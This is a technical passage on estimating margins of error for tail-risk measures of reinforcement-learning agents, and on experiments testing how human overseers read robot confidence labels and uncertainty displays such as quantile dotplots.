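An overseer who reads that an action has a 5% CVaR of −28 can't tell whether the figure is based on three observed losses or three thousand. A margin of error would show the difference, and several methods can provide one. Each depends on an assumption, usually about outcomes that nobody has observed yet.

### Counting complete runs

The plainest method runs a finished agent many times from the same state and counts the share of returns at or below each value. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error of the whole curve at once. If $F(z)$ is the true share of returns at or below $z$, and $\hat F_n(z)$ is the share among $n$ independent runs, then

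$$P\Big(\sup_z |\hat F_n(z) - F(z)| > \varepsilon\Big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right side to 5% gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$. With 1,000 runs, the 95% band is ±4.3 percentage points, whatever the shape of the distribution.

That is far too wide for a 1% tail. Suppose 1,000 runs of action B, which returns 12 except for a 2% chance of −88, contain exactly 20 losses. The band allows any loss probability from 0% to 6.3%. It also allows up to 4.3% of outcomes to be worse than anything in the data, so we can calculate a range for the CVaR only if we know the worst possible return. If that is −100, the 5% CVaR could be anywhere between −98 and 12.

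The inequality applies the same margin across the whole distribution, although sampling error is largest near the median and much smaller in the tails. An overseer who cares about a single threshold, chosen before seeing the runs, can instead use an ordinary confidence interval for a proportion. For 20 losses in 1,000 runs, this interval is about 1.2% to 3.1%. The table compares the two margins at 95% confidence, in percentage points.

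| Runs | Whole curve | One event with a probability of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 | ±0.6 |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 | ±0.2 |
| 100,000 | ±0.43 | ±0.06 |
| 1.8 million | ±0.1 | ±0.01 |

For the single event, about 38,000 runs are enough for a margin of ±0.1 percentage points. Either margin is affordable in a fast simulator, since 1.8 million rollouts would cost under $2 per state at the price of Prasad's audit. But both margins assume independent runs of an unchanged policy, and neither accounts for errors in the simulator. Running a physical robot 38,000 times from one state is not feasible.

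### Bands for a bootstrapped estimate

Bootstrapping reuses each observed step in many possible runs, so it can give a narrower band from less data. Zhang and colleagues derived bands for their method of counting transitions. They proved that, with many samples, the error in the curve behaves like a Gaussian process, a random curve whose values are jointly normal. To get a 95% band, they use the estimated frequencies to simulate this random curve many times and find the width that covers its largest deviation in 95% of the simulations.

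They tested the bands 1,000 times in a small random problem with five states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Returns could lie between 0 and 10.

| Samples per state and action | Whole curve: coverage | Whole curve: margin | 10% quantile: coverage | 10% quantile: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.9% | ±33 points | 91.7% | ±0.40 |
| 100 | 95.6% | ±7.6 points | 94.9% | ±0.09 |
| 1,000 | 95.1% | ±2.4 points | 93.5% | ±0.03 |

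The last row uses 10,000 observed steps in total. A thousand complete runs would give a margin of ±4.3 points and take about 44,000 steps, if each run continued until discounting reduced new rewards to 1% of their undiscounted size. The comparison slightly favors the bootstrapped band, because the main version of the method treats the reward distribution as known.

The margin for a quantile equals the error in the curve divided by the density of returns at that point. Density is low where outcomes are rare, so the 1% quantile would usually have a wider margin than the 10% quantile in the table. The method's quantile intervals also require smooth rewards, so they don't apply when an accident carries a fixed penalty.

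A more serious problem arises when a hazard is missing from the data, because the band then makes no allowance for it. In the simulated curve, the variance of a transition with estimated probability $\hat p$ is proportional to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is zero if the transition never occurred. A hazard with a probability of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 samples. The random test problem probably had few transitions that rare, so its good coverage figures are little evidence of how the band performs when a hazard is missing.

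### Records from another policy

Developers often have thousands of recorded runs of an old policy and want to know the tail risk of a new one before trying it. Importance sampling reweights the old runs. Each one gets a weight equal to the probability that the new policy would have chosen the recorded actions, divided by the probability that the old policy chose them:

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat F(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbb{1}\{G_i \le z\}$$

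Here $G_i$ is the return of run $i$. Chandak and colleagues (2021) and Huang and colleagues (2022) put confidence bands around this estimated curve, which give limits on VaR or CVaR. Zhang and colleagues object that the errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, and that the bands may be too wide because they use worst-case inequalities.

Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses the first action 60% of the time. Each step multiplies a run's weight by 1.2 or 0.8, so the average squared weight grows by 4% per step. After 100 steps it is about 50, so 10,000 recorded runs provide roughly as much information as 200 runs of the new policy. If the new policy always chose the first action, only one recorded run in 1,024 would match its first ten actions.

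The method also assumes that the old policy sometimes took each action the new one would take, and that the records include everything that influenced its choices. The first assumption is hard to meet when estimating tail risk. If the old policy was a careful human driver, the records may contain almost no examples of what happens when a car brakes late.

### Ensembles of quantile networks

Hoel and colleagues, whose driving agent gives up control when its uncertainty is too high, measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the outputs of several quantile networks differ. They add a different random network to each one and never train the added part. Training cancels out the random parts where data are plentiful, so the outputs are similar there, but the random parts still make the outputs differ where data are scarce.

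Another common way to make the networks differ is to train each on its own random resample of the data. Suppose an agent has tried action B 100 times and seen one loss. A resample of 100 tries, drawn with replacement, may contain that loss several times or not at all. If every network fits its resample perfectly, the predictions are as follows.

| Losses in the resample | Share of networks | Predicted 5% CVaR |
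|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 12 |
| 1 | 37% | −8 |
| 2 | 18% | −28 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −48 or lower |

An overseer who sees figures from 12 to −48 has good reason to distrust the average. But if the original 100 tries contain no loss, no resample contains one either, and every network predicts 12.

An ensemble's range of predictions isn't guaranteed to contain the truth. The method relies on networks disagreeing where they are wrong, but networks with similar data and training can share an error. When Prasad averaged five networks, the simulations still refuted most of their top-ranked trade-offs.

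### Conformal bounds and average coverage

Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee, and it doesn't require an accurate critic. A version for returns works as follows:

1. Freeze the agent and the critic, and collect $n$ complete runs that played no part in training.
2. For each run, take the low quantile that the critic predicted at the start and subtract the actual return. The result is positive if the return was worse than the prediction.
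3. Sort these $n$ errors from smallest to largest and pick number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
4. Subtract that error from the critic's prediction in every new run.

The return of a new run then falls below the adjusted bound with probability at most $\alpha$. This requires only exchangeability, which means that the new run could equally well have been any of the calibration runs.

With 1,000 calibration runs and $\alpha = 1\%$, the correction is the tenth-largest error. For $\alpha = 0.1\%$ it is the largest, and with fewer than 999 runs there is no finite bound at that level. This is useful because the method can't produce a figure for a tail too rare for the data. Like VaR, though, the bound limits how often returns are worse than the figure, not how much worse they are.

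The guarantee holds only on average over all runs. Suppose 3% of a car's trips are on ice. A 95% bound could fail on every icy trip and on 2% of the others, and its total coverage would still be 0.97 × 0.98, or just over 95%. An overseer checking the bound on an icy trip would see a figure labelled "95%" that is always wrong there. Failures are likely to be concentrated in states the agent rarely visits, because the critic has the least data on them.

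Calibrating separately for icy trips solves this problem, but it takes at least 99 icy trips to get a finite 1% bound, and someone must already have identified ice as a relevant category. Finer categories need more data. Statisticians have proved that when states vary continuously, no method can guarantee coverage in each state without further assumptions, unless its bounds are too wide to be useful.

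Exchangeability can also fail because of when the overseer checks the bound. If they look only when something seems wrong, the runs they check are not typical of the calibration runs, and coverage on the checked runs may be much lower than 95%.

### Extreme value theory, step by step

None of these methods can estimate how bad returns get beyond the worst few in the data. Extreme value theory, which has a long history in finance and meteorology, does this by assuming a shape for the tail. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, describe the usual procedure, called peaks over threshold. They work with costs, so the signs here are reversed:

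1. Choose a low return $u$ as the threshold.
2. For every return $Z$ below it, calculate the shortfall $Y = u - Z$.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the shortfalls.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate VaR and CVaR at levels rarer than the threshold.

Under the generalised Pareto distribution, the probability that a shortfall is larger than $y$ is

$$P(Y > y) = \Big(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

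The scale $\sigma$ stretches the curve, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly large shortfalls become rare. When $\xi$ is negative, there is a worst possible return. When $\xi$ is zero, the curve is exponential. When $\xi$ is positive, there is no worst return. If $\xi$ is 1 or above, the tail is so heavy that the average shortfall is infinite and the CVaR doesn't exist.

The justification is a theorem that Balkema and de Haan proved in 1974 and Pickands in 1975. For a wide class of distributions, the shortfalls approach this form as the threshold moves further into the tail. The class doesn't include action B's distribution, because its losses are all −88, so its shortfalls are all equal and there is no tail to extrapolate. The same is true of any hazard that causes a fixed loss and is the worst possible outcome.

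Let $p_u$ be the share of returns below the threshold. For any rarer level $\alpha$, the formulas are

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = u - \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\Big[\Big(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\Big)^{\xi} - 1\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = u - \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\Big[1 + \frac{(p_u/\alpha)^{\xi} - 1}{\xi}\Big]$$

When $\xi = 0$, the fraction $((p_u/\alpha)^{\xi} - 1)/\xi$ becomes $\ln(p_u/\alpha)$.

The theorem may not apply if the threshold is too close to ordinary returns, but a threshold too far into the tail leaves too few shortfalls to fit the curve. Davar and colleagues choose the threshold automatically by testing 20 candidates, which leave between 2% and 21% of outcomes in the tail. If the curve fits at none of them, they average the worst observed outcomes instead.

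### One estimate and its margin

Suppose an overseer wants the 0.1% CVaR from 2,000 runs. Only two runs lie that far into the tail, but 100 of them (5%) have returns below −20, by an average of 10. The ratio $p_u/\alpha$ is therefore 50. The mean of a generalised Pareto distribution is $\sigma/(1-\xi)$, so if $\xi = 0.2$, the scale $\sigma$ must be 8. Then $(50^{0.2} - 1)/0.2$ is 5.93, the VaR is −20 − 8 × 5.93 = −67.5, and the CVaR is −20 − 10 × 6.93 = −89.3.

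Other shapes are compatible with the same count and the same average shortfall.

| Shape $\xi$ | Scale $\sigma$ | 0.1% VaR | 0.1% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 12 | −52.6 | −57.1 |
| 0 | 10 | −59.1 | −69.1 |
| 0.2 | 8 | −67.5 | −89.3 |
| 0.4 | 6 | −76.7 | −124.5 |
| 0.6 | 4 | −83.0 | −187.6 |

The CVaR depends heavily on the shape parameter $\xi$, which is hard to estimate. With 100 shortfalls and a true shape of 0.2, the standard (maximum-likelihood) estimate of $\xi$ has a standard error of about 0.12. A 95% interval for the shape therefore runs from about −0.04 to 0.44, and the corresponding CVaR from −66 to −134. This margin is wide, but the band from complete runs would give no useful limit at the 0.1% level.

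A simpler estimate, the method of moments, uses only the mean $\bar Y$ and variance $S^2$ of the shortfalls:

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \frac{\bar Y^2}{S^2}\Big)$$

A single run can noticeably change the CVaR estimate. If the 100 shortfalls have a mean and standard deviation that are both 10, then $\hat\xi = 0$ and the estimated CVaR is −69. Adding one run with a return of −120 raises $\hat\xi$ to 0.17 and lowers the estimated CVaR to −91.

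This estimate is also always below one half. If the true shape is 0.6, the formula can't give a CVaR worse than about −151 in this example, although the right answer is −188. Davar and colleagues used the method of moments in their hedging test because it was more stable than maximum likelihood, but it understates the heaviest tails to an overseer.

### Four tests with learning agents

Researchers have mostly used extreme value theory to train cautious agents. In *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, Somavaji, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots that risked a penalty whenever they moved too fast or leaned too far. They fitted a generalised Pareto curve to the worst 4% of the critic's distribution and compared the resulting agent with three other cautious agents. They also used the order-1 Wasserstein distance to compare each agent's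 predicted returns with its actual returns from one starting state.

| Robot | Steps over the limit, new agent | Steps over the limit, others | Prediction error, new agent | Prediction error, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2.9% | 17–41% | 14.9 | 38–58 |
| Hopper | 3.7% | 11–56% | 0.6 | 29–87 |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 15–20% | 3.3 | 22–47 |

The prediction errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because each agent followed its own policy. An agent that stays within the limits avoids the random penalties, so its returns vary less and are easier to predict. The new agent's returns for Hopper were almost all close to 130. A fair test would evaluate every critic on the same policy.

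The method also fits its curve to samples from the critic's predictions, not to observed returns. It can smooth the critic's tail, but if the predictions leave out a loss, the curve will too. The penalties weren't very rare either. Each step over the limit had a 5% chance of one, so a robot that spent 20 steps over the limit had a 64% chance of at least one penalty.

When Somavaji and colleagues fitted the curve to the worst 10% of the HalfCheetah critic's distribution instead of the worst 4%, the share of steps over the limit rose from 2.9% to 35%. But the measured CVaR improved from 157 to 184, so which threshold was better depended on the safety measure.

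Davar and colleagues could check their results against a known answer. In their first test, a policy with one adjustable number controlled the scale of a cost that followed an exact generalised Pareto distribution. The goal was to optimise CVaR at the 0.2% level using 2,000 samples per update, so the ordinary estimate depended on only four samples. The fitted version approached the best policy faster, and its advantage grew as the tail got heavier. Its CVaR estimate was clearly better only for the heaviest tail, which had a shape parameter of 0.8. This was an ideal case for the method because the curve it assumed was the true one.

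In their second, more realistic test, Davar and colleagues modelled a bank that has sold an option, a contract that may oblige it to pay out if a share price rises. The bank must decide how much of one component of the risk to offset. They simulated a million price paths for each candidate amount and found that offsetting about 60% gave the best 0.1% CVaR. They then trained agents with 1,000 or 10,000 paths per update. Agents trained with the fitted estimate had much lower errors in both the policy and the CVaR than those trained with the ordinary one, especially with 1,000 paths, where the ordinary estimate depends on a single path. Neither version converged on the right answer, because both estimates are biased in small samples.

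Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on eight navigation and speed-control tasks with a cost limit of 25. Their method keeps the average cost plus a fitted tail margin below the limit. Over six training runs per task, the agents' average costs soon fell below the limit and stayed there. On a score that combines return with the rate of violations, the method came first in seven tasks and a close second in the eighth. Agents trained with a constant margin also kept costs below the limit but earned lower returns, so the fitted margin's benefit was not only added caution.

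The fitted margin is less convincing as a figure to show an overseer. Gao and colleagues set the threshold at the average cost, but the theorem doesn't justify fitting the curve from the middle of the distribution. The curve matched their cost data better than a Gaussian did. But in some runs they fitted it to only 10 samples, which gives the shape parameter a standard error of about 0.3 even for an exponential tail.

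They also reused data from earlier policies by multiplying each old cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old one's. This keeps the average right but distorts the tail. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely to take an action, an old cost of 20 enters the fit as 30, a cost that may never have occurred. Ordinary importance sampling would keep the cost at 20 and give it 1.5 times the weight.

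Gao and colleagues and Somavaji and colleagues both offer a proof that modelling the tail separately reduces the variance of extreme quantile estimates. The proof assumes that the tail model has as many samples as the method it is compared with, but only 4% of the data lie beyond a 4% threshold. This makes the tail model look 33 times as precise for the 1% quantile. Counting only the samples that would be in the tail reduces the advantage to a factor of 1.3, and even that requires knowing the threshold's quantile exactly. The real gain comes from assuming that the tail follows a two-parameter curve, so it depends on how accurate that assumption is.

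The most recent test, *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026), extends the approach of Davar and colleagues to neural networks. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained two networks to offset the risk of an option on a share that occasionally jumps upwards. One minimised the ordinary estimate of the 0.1% CVaR and the other minimised the fitted estimate. They then compared the networks' losses on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1%, ranked by what the option would pay.

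| Loss | Ordinary estimate | Fitted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, ordinary paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Worst 5% begins at, ordinary paths | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Mean, extreme paths | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Worst 5% begins at, extreme paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest, extreme paths | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The fitted version lost far less on the extreme paths and did about equally well on ordinary ones. It kept its advantage on the extreme paths when Pérez Mendoza and Godin varied the number of training paths between 50,000 and 400,000. They caution that the result doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk, since only one path in a thousand is extreme. The result is good evidence that the method helps an agent prepare for extremes, but it doesn't show whether the CVaR estimate was accurate.

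### Causes that the data do not contain

Extrapolation assumes that the worst outcomes are larger versions of bad outcomes already in the data. That assumption fails if the worst outcomes have a different cause. Suppose the 100 shortfalls in the worked example come from a drone struggling against wind, and the drone also has a 0.05% chance per run of a battery fire, with a return of −1,000. There is a 37% chance that 2,000 runs contain no fire. If they contain none, the fitted 0.1% CVaR would be about −89, while the true figure is about −550, and more data on wind would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

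Davar and colleagues acknowledge that the most extreme outcomes may not have happened yet, but reasonably argue that large, less extreme ones are the best available evidence about them. The usual alternative, averaging the worst observed runs, can't account for the battery fire either, and its estimate of the wind risk is much noisier. As a safeguard, both hedging methods go back to the ordinary average when the curve fits badly, though Pérez Mendoza and Godin add that passing the test of fit doesn't prove that the tail has the assumed form.

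The reply shows that extreme value theory can be the better estimator, but it doesn't answer the objection. A test of fit can only use shortfalls that occurred, so it can't detect the risk of a fire that never happened. The experiments don't answer the objection either, because all their dangers were present in training. In the hedging test, about 2.5% of price paths contain a jump, so even the smallest training set had more than 1,200 paths with one.

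An overseer should therefore read the fitted CVaR as an estimate for causes that have already appeared, and ask for separate stress tests of known hazards such as fire. A negative shape parameter needs particular care because it makes the fitted curve end at a fixed value, which an overseer could easily mistake for a guarantee that no return will be lower. With $\xi = -0.2$, the curve in the worked example ends at −80.

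## Experiments with people: do overseers use tail information well?

A forecast with an accurate margin of error still fails if the overseer misreads it, ignores it, or follows it when it is wrong. Researchers do not appear to have tested how well people prevent rare, large losses when shown an agent's learned return distribution. The evidence comes from related experiments in which people either supervised robots that displayed a level of confidence or made decisions using forecasts of bus arrivals, sports scores and overnight frost.

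### A robot with a confidence label

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) recruited 155 people online to supervise a simulated robot on a 31-by-8 grid. The robot had to reach a goal across mostly hidden ground. Debris could knock it off course when it drove itself, and a crater ended the task in failure. Participants could let the robot drive, steer it by hand or abort, and could switch between driving modes at any time.

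Each task started with 5 bonus points. Participants lost 5 points for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move by hand, so steering 30 squares by hand lost them as many points as aborting. Someone choosing only between aborting and letting the robot carry on should therefore have aborted if the chance of failure was above 60%.

Before each task, a program simulated the robot's policy 100 times and added up the rewards in each run: 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a crater and −1 per move. It turned the 100 totals into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", and displayed the label in a sentence above the map, such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

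Some participants got these informed labels and others got labels chosen at random. Independently of this, some got a robot that followed its policy and others got one that followed it only half the time and otherwise moved at random. Everyone also did a set of tasks without any label.

The informed labels came from rollouts of a known model, not from a learned critic. The program simulated the same map and rules that the robot would face, so its 100 totals were samples from the true return distribution. The experiment therefore tests how people use a summary of accurate data. The erratic robot is a likely exception because, as Conlon and colleagues describe it, the program always simulated the normal policy. The "informed" labels for that robot therefore probably described better driving than it would do.

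### How the label summarises the returns

The label depends on a score that compares returns above and below a threshold $z^*$, which the experiment set at zero. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, give the sound form of it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{U - L}{U + L}, \qquad U = \mathbb{E}\big[(Z - z^*)^+\big], \quad L = \mathbb{E}\big[(z^* - Z)^+\big]$$

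Here $U$ is the average amount by which the return exceeds the threshold, counting zero when it doesn't, and $L$ is the average shortfall. The score runs from −1, when every return is below the threshold, to 1, when every return is above it.

The formula printed in the 2022 paper can't produce that range. It puts the plain ratio $U/L$ into an exponential, whereas the later paper uses minus the logarithm of the ratio. If $U$ and $L$ are both positive, the printed version gives scores between −1 and 0, and a better robot gets a lower score. The 2022 paper defines $L$ as negative, so a better robot gets a higher score, but the scores are then limited to between 0 and 1. A robot that was certain to fail would have "fair" confidence. Since participants with informed labels saw both "very bad" and "very good", the software presumably used a working formula.

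The sound version is still a poor summary of tail risk. The difference $U - L$ is the mean return minus the threshold, so the score is that difference divided by the average distance from the threshold. The table gives the score for the three actions from earlier sections: A always returns 10, B returns 12 except for a 2% chance of −88, and C returns 12 except for a 5% chance of −28. The last two columns show a variant that Israelsen and colleagues suggest for telling such cases apart, which squares the distances from the threshold before averaging them.

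| Action | Score | Label | Score with squares | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | very good | 1 | very good |
| B | 0.74 | good | −0.05 | fair |
| C | 0.78 | very good | 0.55 | good |

If B's loss had a probability of 1% instead of 2%, its ordinary score would be 0.86, or "very good". Israelsen and colleagues warn that a moderately positive score can result from likely small gains combined with very unlikely large losses. Squaring separates B from C, but Israelsen and colleagues expect people without technical training to find squared figures harder to interpret.

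The label was also coarse. If the goal is 30 moves away and the crater is halfway, a success returns about 70 and a failure about −115. The label is then "very good" for any chance of failure below 8% and "good" up to about 27%, so a participant couldn't have told a 1% risk from a 7% risk. With 100 rollouts, a 1% hazard also has a 37% chance of never appearing in the data behind the label.

### What the labels changed

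Participants had fewer failures with informed labels than with none. Conlon and colleagues report a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, but their test statistic of 19.8 over 904 tasks gives a V of about 0.15. The robot's driving made a larger difference, with a V of 0.35 between the good driver and the erratic one. Both tests treat tasks as independent, although each participant did about eight, so the results look more certain than they are.

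People aborted more often when a label was present. The test compares successes, failures and aborts together, so part of the benefit may have come from people aborting tasks that would otherwise have failed. Under the bonus rules, aborting such a task saved 2 points out of 5. Replacing failures with aborts helps an overseer who wants to prevent a very large loss, but it may not help one who needs the task done.

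Ratings of trust in the robot rose slightly with informed labels, but not significantly (p = 0.06 for its capability and 0.25 for its reliability). Good driving raised both ratings by at least one standard deviation. A second paper, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), reports increased trust, but it isn't independent confirmation, because a project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers under the same 155-person study.

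Participants steered more by hand when the label was "bad" or "very bad" and left more to the robot when it was "fair" or better. Most worryingly, Conlon and colleagues noticed that people tended to follow the label whether or not it was accurate. The researchers left the random labels out of their tests of failures and trust, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a wrong label does. The amount of harm matters a great deal for learned critics, because simulations have contradicted many of their strongest risk predictions.

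Participants had little chance to find out that a label was worthless, because they saw only about four tasks with labels and a robot with "good" confidence can still fail by bad luck.

### Updating the report during a task

A forecast made at the start goes out of date when the surroundings change. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, developed a method that decides when to make a new one:

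1. Before the task, the program simulates many runs, stores the states it expects at each step and reports a confidence score.
2. At each step, it compares what the robot observes with the stored prediction. It computes a surprise index, the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one.
3. If the index falls below a limit, here 0.05, the program simulates the rest of the task from the current state and reports a new score.

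They tested it without human participants, using a simulated robot that delivered cargo to whichever of three goals had the highest score. In 100 attempts per condition, when the obstacles moved during the task, updating the score led to more deliveries than scoring once at the start, but it made no difference when they stayed put. The version in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) also ran on a real robot, and a demonstration showed a person adjusting the robot's autonomy, but this wasn't an experiment with people either. Another project page, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, describes a 21-person study with a live robot but gives no results.

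The 2024 paper also leaves the logarithm out of its confidence formula. As printed, the formula can't give a score below 0.5, which the paper's scale labels "fair confidence".

A learned critic has an advantage here because it gives a new return distribution in every state without simulation. But both kinds of forecast depend on a model or on training data, and the trigger responds to surprising observations, which are evidence that the model or data no longer fit. The trigger can't warn of a hazard before something unexpected is observed, and it will sometimes give false alarms. Even when the model is exactly right, the index falls below 0.05 at about one step in 20 if the measurements vary continuously.

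### Showing people a learned risk value

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed people numbers from learned critics, although these were averages and not distributions. One critic predicted the agent's task reward, and another predicted its future safety violations. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, while an adversary sometimes replaced its actions with harmful ones. One version of the agent had no protection, and the other used one of three safety methods.

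The 270 participants watched videos of the agent and saw one of three explanations. The first gave the two critics' values in the riskiest states. The second was a graph summarising how the agent moves between types of situation, and the third added the critics' values to that graph. Participants answered three questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. They then picked the safer of the two agents. Each combination of explanation and safety method had 30 participants.

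| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agent | Correct answers, protected agent | Participants who picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' values | 48% | 69% | 63 of 90 |
| Graph | 60% | 74% | 76 of 90 |
| Graph with values | 60% | 77% | 73 of 90 |

People did worst with the values alone. For one safety method, 12 of the 30 people who saw only the values picked the safer agent, which is no better than guessing, compared with 25 of 30 who saw the graph. Adding the values to the graph made no difference for the unprotected agent and slightly reduced the number of people who picked the safer agent. Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, but its lead of about 4 percentage points for the protected agent is small enough to be due to chance.

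These results are a warning against showing overseers a risk number and assuming that they can work out from it what the agent will do. They don't show that risk values are useless, because the values-only group saw isolated moments, while the graph also showed where the agent ended up.

People seem to want to know how a robot fails as well as how often. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, showed 112 people real test results for household robots and analysed the answers of 101. Each person judged 16 tasks using different combinations of information, which could include a success rate and a description of a likely failure, for the task itself or for a similar one. Each type of information made people more likely to say they knew enough to judge the robot. Success rates had the larger effect, but participants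 also valued the descriptions highly.

A CVaR of −28 doesn't tell the overseer whether to expect a dropped vase or a collision, which call for different precautions. However, Sheidlower and colleagues used descriptions of the most likely failure, and they note that users may also need to know the worst one. The average success rate was about 66%, so these failures were not rare. Users may also feel well informed and still make poor decisions.

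### Dots, curves and sentences

Better evidence on how to draw a distribution comes from bus riders. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) introduced the quantile dotplot for small phone screens. To draw one with 20 dots, a program takes 20 evenly spaced quantiles of the forecast and places a dot at each, stacking dots that fall close together. Each dot stands for 5% of outcomes, so a rider can count dots instead of judging areas under a curve.

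QR-DQN already stores its prediction in almost this form, as a list of equally likely returns. A critic with 50 quantiles could fill a 50-dot plot directly.

Kay and colleagues asked 541 people, most of them users of a bus app, to estimate probabilities such as the chance that a bus would come within ten minutes. Each person used four displays. The figures below show how much the estimates varied when the true probability was 50%.

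| Display | Standard deviation of estimates |
|---|---|
| 20 dots | 11 points |
| 100 dots | 13 points |
| Smooth density curve | 13 points |
| 50 stripes | 16 points |

The standard deviation for the density curve was about 1.15 times that for 20 dots. With 100 dots the advantage disappeared, probably because people stopped counting and judged the shape instead. People were also more confident with 20 dots, and that was the only condition in which higher confidence went with smaller errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.18). People rated the density curve as more attractive, at 66 out of 100 compared with 43 for the dots.

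In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested how well people make decisions, rather than estimate probabilities, using ten displays. Each of 408 people used one display to make 40 decisions about when to go to the bus stop. They earned coins for time spent on something enjoyable and lost coins for waiting at the stop, and the coins determined their bonus. After each decision, they saw when the bus came.

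Fernandes and colleagues scored each decision by its expected payoff as a share of the best possible expected payoff, which removes the luck of when a particular bus arrived. By the last decision, people shown 50 dots reached 97% of the optimum, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time (95% interval 2 to 8). Their decisions were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, 4 less than without uncertainty information. People shown cumulative curves, which gave the chance of still catching the bus at each moment, did nearly as well, although earlier researchers had thought such curves too hard for the public.

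Describing the uncertainty in a sentence gave mixed results. Each sentence gave the time after which the bus would come with a probability of 60%, 85% or 99%, which is a single quantile, like VaR. People improved with practice when they saw the 60% or 99% sentence. Those who saw the 85% sentence hardly improved and did about as well as people with no uncertainty information. Decisions with 20 dots were on average about as good as those with the 99% sentence, but fewer of them were bad. An overseer who gets one VaR figure likewise depends on whoever chose the level.

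### Good estimates and good decisions

A display that helps people estimate a probability may not help them decide what to do. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020), participants managed a fantasy sports team. A chart showed the points the team might score with and without a new player. Participants first estimated how often the team would score more with the player than without, then decided whether to pay $1 million of game money for a better chance at a $3.17 million award.

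The team had a 50% chance of the award without the player, so paying was worthwhile only if the player raised this by at least 1/3.17, or about 32 percentage points. At that threshold, the team would score more with the player than without 74% of the time. Each participant saw one of four displays: an interval containing 95% of outcomes, a density curve, 20 dots or an animation of possible outcomes. They made 32 scored pairs of judgements, half with the averages marked on the chart and half without.

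Dots gave the least biased estimates but not the least biased decisions. When the distributions were narrow relative to the chart, people made unbiased decisions from density curves with no average marked. When the distributions were wide, every display led to substantial bias. Most participants said they judged the distance between the two distributions and ignored their widths, and many switched strategies during the experiment.

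Marking the mean made decisions slightly worse in most cases. This complicates risk reports because an overseer who sees a CVaR also needs the mean to know how much average return a cautious choice would give up. Fernandes and colleagues found in their pilot tests that showing the most likely arrival time alongside a distribution made little difference, so the effect may depend on the task. A designer could test displays with and without the mean on the people who will use them.

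The 95% interval leaves out the worst 2.5% of outcomes, so it can miss tail risk. For action B, it would be a single point at 12.

### Adding confidence in the forecast

An overseer also needs to know how far to trust the curve. Participants in *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) saw a 20-dot forecast of the night's lowest temperature, sometimes with a statement of the forecaster's confidence. They decided how to allocate resources against the cold in a task modelled on emergency aid for alpaca farmers in Peru.

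People made more cautious decisions when the forecaster was less confident. In a second experiment, they also became more cautious when the dots were more spread out. Since people used both kinds of information, Padilla and colleagues recommend showing both. For a learned return distribution, the dots would represent chance in the world, and the confidence statement would represent the agent's lack of data.

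More caution isn't always better, however. The experiments also used a forecaster's stated confidence, and an agent would need another way to estimate confidence. One obvious option is to measure disagreement within a group of networks, although this can't reveal a loss that every network has missed. Padilla and colleagues also note that words such as "low confidence" mean different things to different people.

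The alternative is to show the rival forecasts. According to research that Padilla and colleagues review, people who see several experts' estimates usually average them, and dots or density curves help them combine forecasts better than intervals or single figures do. Averaging suits a temperature forecast, but it can discard the warning given by a wide range of predictions. In the earlier example of networks trained on resampled data, the predicted CVaRs ranged from 12 to −48 or lower and averaged about −8, while the true figure was −28.

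### Displays for a one-in-a-hundred loss

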